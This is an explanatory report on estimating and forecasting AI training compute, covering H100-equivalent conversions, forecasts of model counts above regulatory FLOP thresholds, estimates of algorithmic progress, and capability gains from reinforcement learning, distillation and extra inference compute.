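Outsiders who know nothing about a particular site can start from chip sales or a company's total stock of chips. To add up different chips, they convert each one to "H100 equivalents" by dividing its speed by the H100's. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100 equivalents at 2.5 per chip.

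The answer depends on which speed is used in the division. The table uses the dense ratings given earlier. Its last column uses the measured speeds at which services generated answers with DeepSeek-R1. These deployments differed in software and prompt length.

| Chip | BF16 rating | FP8 rating | Highest rating of each chip | Writing DeepSeek-R1 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
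| B200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 | not measured |

A million Rubin chips would count as 4 million H100s in BF16 and 8.8 million in FP8. If a developer trains in BF16, using the FP8 figure would more than double the estimate of the chips' training capacity. How an H20 compares with an H100 depends even more on the task. It is rated at about a seventh of an H100's performance but can generate text faster for a single user.

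The choice of number format also affects measured growth rates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. As Rubin chips replace older ones, the computing power of the same sales would grow faster if measured in FP8 than in BF16.

Sometimes outsiders don't know what chips a company has and must estimate its compute from its electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,380 watts including its share of server and cooling power, based on Epoch AI's overhead factors. At that rate, 1.9 gigawatts would power 1.38 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate is higher,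 presumably because many of OpenAI's chips are newer and do more arithmetic per watt.

Estimating the compute of one training run from such a total requires several more guesses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and development and the rest to inference, and in 2024 most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, all of OpenAI's final runs together used less than a quarter of its compute and less than 4% of the world's.

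### Forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold

Regulators also want to know how many models their thresholds will cover in future years. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assume that developers put 40% of it into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. In their forecast, the largest run gets between 5% and 50% of the training compute.

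They divide the rest by size, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of all training compute and the next tenfold range down took about 9%. Models in the upper range each need about ten times as much compute, so the two ranges contain similar numbers of models. The forecast therefore has a steady 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. The number above a fixed threshold rises faster each year, because the largest runs keep growing and more of the range below them passes the threshold.

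Epoch AI instead projects the compute of the largest training run from spending on its hardware, the hardware's speed per dollar and the run's duration. It then assumes that other models' compute will be distributed below that maximum as it has been historically. In the median scenario, training compute grows by a factor of 4.6 each year.

| Forecast | Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
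|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | end of 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| Kumar and Manning | end of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Kumar and Manning | end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI | start of 2027 | not given | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | start of 2030 | not given | over 200 (60 to 500) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one. The two forecasts agree fairly well for the end of 2026, but they draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. That database covers only notable models, so both forecasts may miss many smaller ones.

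Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within the 90% intervals. However, they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years. For the end of 2024, which was not in the fitted data, the method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had counted 24. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year. By its estimates, the first model to do so was Grok 3, which came out in February 2025.

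Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that it can't confidently place below the threshold. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the count of 33 is consistent with Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year, but it can't be used to check forecasts for 2026. Only two entries have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Adding Grok 4, which came later, brings the total to three, which is at the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025.

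Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of all AI compute goes into training released models. This looks too high, because the figures for OpenAI suggest a share of less than a quarter, and OpenAI trains more than most companies. When more compute goes to experiments and inference, less is left for the large final runs that the forecast counts.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him as saying that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some much less. They included models that had advanced the state of the art.

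Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks was objecting to a proposed legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic supports. The article gives no calculation for the 10^27 figure and names no models.

Both statements could be true, since "most" allows for a few much larger Claude models, and Sacks may have been referring to other companies. But the largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of Sacks's figure.

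McCandlish's post doesn't name the models, give their totals or explain how Anthropic counted. According to the opening comment of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning. That doesn't settle whether they include private synthetic data, which counts toward the total under the European Commission's guidelines. If they don't, a Claude model just below 10^26 by Anthropic's count could be above it by the Commission's.

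Epoch AI's list has no estimates for the 2026 Claude models to compare with the disclosure. Its latest Claude entries, both from 2025, are Sonnet 4 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Opus 4 figure speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. If Anthropic had scaled up at the industry's rate of about five times a year, a successor to Opus 4 would have reached about 7.5 × 10^26 in 2026.

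Anthropic had enough chips for larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that it was using 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% of the H100's BF16 rating, those chips could perform 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take less than 3% of that total. An outsider who guessed that the largest run took a quarter of the total would get 9 × 10^26, close to Sacks's figure, even if they were right about the chips, number format and utilization.

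One outsider has shown how little a single disclosed limit settles. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 series used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter:

6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure, Nesov revised the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

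6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Nesov also switched the assumed format from FP8 to BF16 and cut the assumed number of chips from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. The new numbers fit the limit, but so would many others, such as a larger model trained on fewer tokens. They also depend on the Opus 4 series being among the models McCandlish meant. Nesov thinks Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10^26.

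### Predicting capability from compute trends

Some forecasts extrapolate the growth in training compute, then use the past link between compute and performance to predict future models' capabilities. For Claude, that link has shifted. Anthropic's chief science officer published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives the charted loss as 0.279 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and 0.243 for Opus 5.5 (September 2026).

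Kaplan attributes most of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay among the leaders without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders can't test this because Anthropic published the models' losses but not the compute used for each model.

OpenAI's models show a similar break in trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes 13 models that OpenAI tested on text from its own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the improvement in 2026, though the losses alone don't show how much of it came from better methods and how much from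 larger runs.

Forecasters who rely on the old link between training compute and capability can overestimate the compute used to train a strong model, as McCandlish says outsiders have done with Claude. They can also underestimate how capable a model will be when they know its training run was small. Forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP can be too high as well, because developers who improve their models without larger runs will train fewer models above that level.

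Differences between developers add to the problem. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

Total compute may be a better basis for forecasts than the largest run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Much of it goes to the experiments that produce better algorithms, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But forecasting from total compute would require an estimate of how much improvement a given amount of experimentation produces. Epoch AI left algorithmic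 progress out of its 2025 forecast, partly because estimates of the past rate of progress were so uncertain.

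## How better algorithms lower the compute a capability needs

The algorithmic multiplier is the ratio of the compute an old method needs to the compute a new one needs to reach the same result. Estimates of its growth range from about 2 to 60 times a year. At 3 times a year, developers need a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same result. Developers almost never train a large model with both old and new methods, so researchers have to infer the ratio from past models or small experiments.

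### Fitting a formula to a decade of models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from the scaling law that predicts a model's loss from its parameters N and training tokens D, and let both become more valuable over time:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective data = D × e^(b × years)

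The constants a and b come from comparing models of different dates and sizes. If a year of progress made each parameter worth 1.3 of the previous year's and each token worth 2.1, a training run of the same size would have about 2.7 times (1.3 × 2.1) as much effective compute.

The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, which most writers round to 3. The NeurIPS version gives a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 1.5 to 64 each year.

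The central estimate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Training runs also grew steadily in those years, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better methods and more compute. The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since called this assumption clearly false and accepts that it could make the estimated growth rate much too high.

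### Removing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They trained small transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The components and the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

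Other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers (the software that cuts text into tokens) raise the total to about 76. That is still about 1/290 of 22,000.

Gundlach's team thinks the missing gains appear only in larger runs. When they trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, the part of the loss that training can reduce fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute. If an LSTM needs C operations to reach some loss, a transformer needs a number proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The gain from switching is then

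f(C) ∝ C / C^0.72 = C^0.28

so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the experiments it rose from 7.9 to 29 as the target loss became harder to reach. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for a notable model's compute in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers is worth a factor of 352.

Another gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's researchers showed with their Chinchilla model that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. At the 2023 scale, this change gives a gain of a factor of 3.7. The remaining innovations contribute a further factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023.

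This total depends on extending trends from runs of less than 10^18 FLOP to runs more than 10,000 times as large. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as about 36,000, equivalent to a gain of 1.8 to 2.6 times a year.

### Finding the smallest model that matches an earlier one

The highest estimates come from measuring how soon someone matches an existing model with less compute. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of 12 score levels, Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over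 time.

Across the 12 lines, the median fall in required compute was 16-fold per year, and an average using weights that Scher chose was about 60-fold. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba provide a simple check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, with about a tenth of the training compute.

The individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week, so the difference probably reflects how efficiently each company was already training its models. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B from the data lowers the weighted average to 44 and leaves the median at 16. After considering other evidence, Scher estimates 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of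 2 to 200.

A critic in the comments agreed that 3 times a year is too low for this kind of catching up, but argued that Scher's figures are too high. Developers may tune newer models to popular tests, and reasoning models use extra compute when answering, which the training total leaves out. The critic still predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

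### Why the estimates differ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on a common scale and estimated a sixfold gain each year. That figure depends heavily on just 12 of Meta's Llama models, which the researchers used to estimate how much capability rises with compute. Ho, who also worked on that paper, reviewed all the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and settled on a tenfold gain each year.

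| Estimate | Measure of performance | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | loss | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | loss | 2.7 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | test scores | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho's review | overall capability | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | test scores | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200 |

The ranges aren't directly comparable because the first shows only what happens if one exponent is wrong, while Scher's is a personal judgment about all the evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4 times a year.

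Estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Loss on ordinary text mostly reflects pretraining. Test scores also rise when developers train a model to follow instructions or reason at length, so the same model can show a larger gain on tests than on loss.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose developers train a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year but never change the design. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But Gundlach et al. estimate that their advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant factor of 2, so by that comparison their efficiency doesn't grow. A high rate of progress measured against an old method can therefore occur without any progress over current methods.

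Most of these estimates also count better data as algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, it would have risen about a million-fold in that time, yet Ho notes that the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better training text, including text generated by other models.

Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. The 3% figure excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. The European Commission likewise excludes the larger model's training compute when it counts the smaller model's.

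Distillation helps developers catch up to existing models faster, but it helps less at the frontier because it requires a more capable model to learn from. A 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to match existing models therefore doesn't mean the best developers' methods improve that fast.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and methods improve at a steady rate, the compute it will take later is

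compute needed = 10^26 / (gain per year)^years

The table applies this to three of the rates. The chip counts assume H100s training in BF16 at 40% utilization for 90 days. By the same calculation, the original run would need about 32,500 chips.

| Gain per year | Compute needed after two years | H100s for 90 days | Time to fall below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,600 | 25 months |
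| 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 12 months |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 9 | 7 months |

At any of these rates, the compute needed for the capability soon falls below the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, it is still just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 after two years. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, one eight-chip server could train the model in a little over three months by then.

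The 758 H100s allowed under the US limit on data centers that serve Chinese companies could perform 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. If better algorithms cut the compute a capability needs by a factor of 10 each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today could be developed on those chips in a 90-day run about 20 months from now.

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), as algorithms improve, governments that want to prevent the training of dangerous models would have to keep lowering the compute threshold and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer chip were eventually enough to train such a model, controlling training through compute would probably become infeasible.

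The last row of the table is the least reliable. It extends a noisy trend in test scores, and it holds only if better data and distillation keep delivering gains as models get much smaller. Ho and colleagues warned that even their slower rate is not good evidence that developers can train extremely small models to match much larger ones. A rate of 10 times a year is closer to the middle of the estimates.

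### Wider access and stronger leading models

Falling compute requirements help large developers as well as small ones. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given capability takes less compute, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of compute produces a more capable model. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had described the same two effects for training data.

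Suppose three developers can train models with at most 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, and a capability would take 10^27 FLOP with current methods. If better algorithms cut the compute needed tenfold each year for all three, the largest developer reaches the capability after one year, the middle one after two and the smallest after three. By the time the middle developer reaches it, the largest one's run is equivalent to 10^28 FLOP with the original methods.

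New capabilities should therefore usually appear first in the largest runs. A compute threshold can cover those first models and still miss later ones that reach the same abilities with less compute. How much warning governments get depends on how quickly other developers follow. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is one year behind. If it falls threefold a year, that developer is about two years behind.

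The performance effect also lets a developer advance the state of the art without a larger training run, as Anthropic says it did in 2026 with models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold set above the leading developers' runs could then miss even the first model with a new capability.

Access also depends on the hardware needed to run a finished model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. People who run a released model do not have to train it, so a limit on training compute would not restrict them.

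### When gains appear only in large runs

The example with three developers assumes that new methods help everyone equally. If the gains grow with scale, large developers benefit more. Gundlach's team estimates total algorithmic progress over a decade at perhaps 20-fold for models trained with 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would predict for the same period. At the scale of notable models in 2023, the team estimates that the gain was in the thousands.

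Such methods also do less to bring capabilities below a compute threshold. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one up to 10^24 FLOP, and its advantage then grows in proportion to C^0.28. For a capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 100^0.28, or 3.6, so it now takes 2.8 × 10^25. A developer limited to 10^23 FLOP gains nothing. The method can't bring a capability that used to take more than 10^24 FLOP below that level, because runs up to that size perform no better than before.

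Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) applies this reasoning to limits on training runs. Using figures from an earlier version of the MIT study, it compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain for developers whose runs kept growing with a 155-fold gain for runs held at 10^18 FLOP. Holding runs at that size lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the one-time switch to transformers, so later progress at that scale was even slower. Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual figure of a threefold efficiency gain per year suggests.

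A cap might also slow the discovery of new methods. An idea that looks useless in a small experiment could be valuable in a large one, and researchers who couldn't run large experiments might never find out.

However, this evidence comes mainly from network designs and measurements of loss. Distillation and better data have clearly helped small models, and some data techniques may help them more than large ones. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor training text improved small training runs but harmed those with enough compute. Alibaba's newer model also shows that the compute needed for a given score can fall tenfold within months, whatever the cause. Scale dependence therefore protects a threshold against some kinds of progress, but probably only weakly against developers who can learn from a stronger model's outputs.

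### Falling prices are a different measure

The price of using AI has fallen quickly too, but prices depend on more than algorithms. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% each quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

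Prices fell fastest soon after a model first reached a given score, dropping 75-fold a year. Two years later they were falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors force the price down. Such competition can lower prices without any improvement in algorithms. Cheaper or faster chips also lower prices, as does serving more users on each chip.

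Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that the price of a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open models, which any company can host. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about 3-fold a year from algorithms.

Even this remainder is a fall in the cost of running models, which can change differently from the cost of training them. Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B but cost more to use, because its price per token was similar and its answers were much longer. If training compute fell 13-fold a year, as the price did, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP in two years. At the 3-fold annual rate often used for training, it would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly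 20 times as much.

### Whether AI is speeding up the research

AI systems that help with research could make algorithms improve faster, but the evidence so far is indirect. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very-high-effort code on about 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. That suggests AI is making programmers more productive, but it doesn't show how much their work improved training efficiency. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 could partly reflect AI-assisted research, though larger training runs could also explain it. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a lasting speedup in their data from 2012 to 2023.

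Forecasts of what happens once AI does most of the research often depend on a number r, the return to research effort. Each time total research effort doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. If r is above 1, AI could keep improving AI at an accelerating pace without more chips. If r is below 1, the process slows down.

Ho reports that published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Many are based on progress of 3 times a year, and would be several times higher if the true rate were 10 times a year. But they also count gains as the result of research that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting for this would lower the estimates. Ho considers a runaway acceleration possible but less likely than before reviewing this evidence. Epoch AI's page also summarizes a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back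 by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only if developers have enough training compute to use them. In that case, automated researchers could invent much better methods with little immediate effect, because capabilities would rise only as training runs grew. Ho points out that this limit may apply less to better data, which could improve models without larger runs.

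## Capability gained after the main training run

A model can gain capability after pretraining in ways that add little or nothing to its counted training compute. Reinforcement learning (RL) improves it through practice on scored tasks, and distillation trains it on a stronger model's output. More computation at inference lets it work longer on each question. The EU's count of training compute includes RL but excludes the compute used to train a larger teacher model and to answer customers' questions.

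### Reinforcement learning

Developers began with very little RL and have increased it quickly. The figures below come from different kinds of measurement, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Model | RL relative to pretraining | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | more than 10% | cost of all post-training |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | a chart in xAI's launch video |
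| Composer 1.5 | more than 100% | compute for all post-training |
| Beam | more than 200% | chip-days |

The first figure comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), and the second from DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The Composer figure is secondhand, from the marketing company Digital Applied. Chip-hours overstate RL's share of operations because chips spend most of RL generating answers, and they do fewer operations per hour then than in pretraining. Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 5% to 20% in RL and 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's share of operations would be about half its share of chip-hours.

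An RL operation can add more capability than a pretraining operation because the gain depends on the factor by which RL compute grows, and multiplying it takes few operations while the total is small. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord examined OpenAI's published curves for its reasoning models on AIME, a mathematics competition. A 100-fold increase in RL compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimates that 10 times as much RL compute has the same effect as 3 times as much inference compute, and that 1,000 times as much inference compute has the same effect as 100 times as much pretraining compute. Together, these estimates imply that 10 times as much RL compute has about the same effect as 2.2 times as much pretraining compute.

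Suppose pretraining took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer raises RL from 1% of that amount to 10%. This adds 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Getting the same gain from pretraining would take another 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 13 times as much. The total with RL is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, but the model would perform like one with 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and the original amount of RL.

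RL loses its compute advantage over pretraining as it grows. Once RL compute matches pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase in RL takes 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times what pretraining would need for the same gain. By Ord's rates, the two break even when RL makes up a quarter of the total compute. Ord therefore expected the gains that RL delivers for little compute to end soon after 2025.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar balance in chess models. They pretrained small models on human games and then used RL on puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Their fitted formula gives 20% to 28% for models of 50 million to 680 million parameters. The match with Ord's rates may be partly luck, since those rates are rough and the chess models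 are tiny.

RL also has a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C is RL compute, C_mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depends on the method, and calculating the model's final layer in FP32 raised it from 52% to 61%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found predictions reliable up to about twice the measured compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Neither result supports forecasting scores at 100 times the RL compute.

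### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Counting the teacher's training would raise DistilBERT's total from 3% to 103% of its teacher's training compute. The gap can be much larger for current models. Suppose a teacher like DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, writes 10 billion tokens of private training text for a student with 8 billion parameters. The table leaves out the student's own pretraining.

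| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student on the text | 4.8 × 10^20 |
| The same, plus writing the text | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The European Commission's method gives the middle figure. Counting the teacher's training would better reflect where the student's ability came from. But it would also count the same run again for every student trained from that teacher, and a developer who uses another company's model as the teacher usually can't find out how much compute went into it.

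To build DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming and other fields, using the same base model and large amounts of RL for each. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. Models trained on that data scored only slightly below the specialists, and further RL closed the gap. DeepSeek doesn't give operation counts for the specialists or the final model. The Commission's exemption for a larger teacher doesn't obviously cover specialists of the same size that were built to improve the final model, so their RL should arguably count toward that model's compute.

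A model can sometimes serve as its own teacher. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the coding company Cursor, describes inserting a hint where the model made a mistake, then training the model without the hint to match the predictions it makes with the hint. Producing the teacher's predictions takes only some extra inference.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero repeated a similar cycle many times. The program searched ahead to find better Go moves than its network would choose without searching, trained the network on those moves, and searched again with the improved network. It didn't need a stronger program to learn from. After 40 days it had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739. Ord thinks language models might improve in the same way, but says the process could also stall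 quickly.

### More computation per question

According to Ord, OpenAI's curve for o1 shows that using 100 times more inference compute per question raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The gain was roughly constant, at about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved at nearly the same rate on another AIME test. Some other combinations of model and test level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

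The extra computation can go into one long chain of reasoning or into many separate answers. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP with a 400-billion-parameter model and 8 × 10^13 FLOP with a 40-billion-parameter model.

| | Training | Inference per question |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, 1 answer | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 8 × 10^14 FLOP |
| Small model, 10 answers | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 × 10^14 FLOP |
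| Small model, 1,000 answers | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 × 10^16 FLOP |

For the same inference compute, the small model gets ten attempts. If each has an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. That helps if a program can identify the right answer, for example by running tests on code. Without such a check, the user might pick the most common answer, which fails when the model usually makes the same mistake. If a question is too hard for the model, every attempt may have almost no chance of being right.

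By Ord's exchange rate, the small model would need to spend about 1,000 answers' worth of computation on each question to make up for 100 times less training. That would be 100 times as much compute per question as the large model uses. Because the small model took less compute to train, its total compute would still be lower for the first 240 million questions. A popular chatbot would soon pass that number, so the small model would use less compute overall only for smaller workloads, such as a few thousand hard problems.

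### How much training inference can replace

It is uncertain how much extra pretraining a given increase in inference is equivalent to. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites estimates that ten times more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests treating each tenfold increase in inference as a roughly fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining. The table applies the low estimate, this rule and the high estimate to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

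| Inference per question | Low (0.5) | Ord's rule (0.7) | High (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 100 times as much | 1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 times as much | 1 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^28 |

The last row is the least reliable, because the estimates describe modest changes from current practice and many methods stop helping well before a 10,000-fold increase. Ord noted that laboratories were quickly raising this limit. OpenAI had already shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

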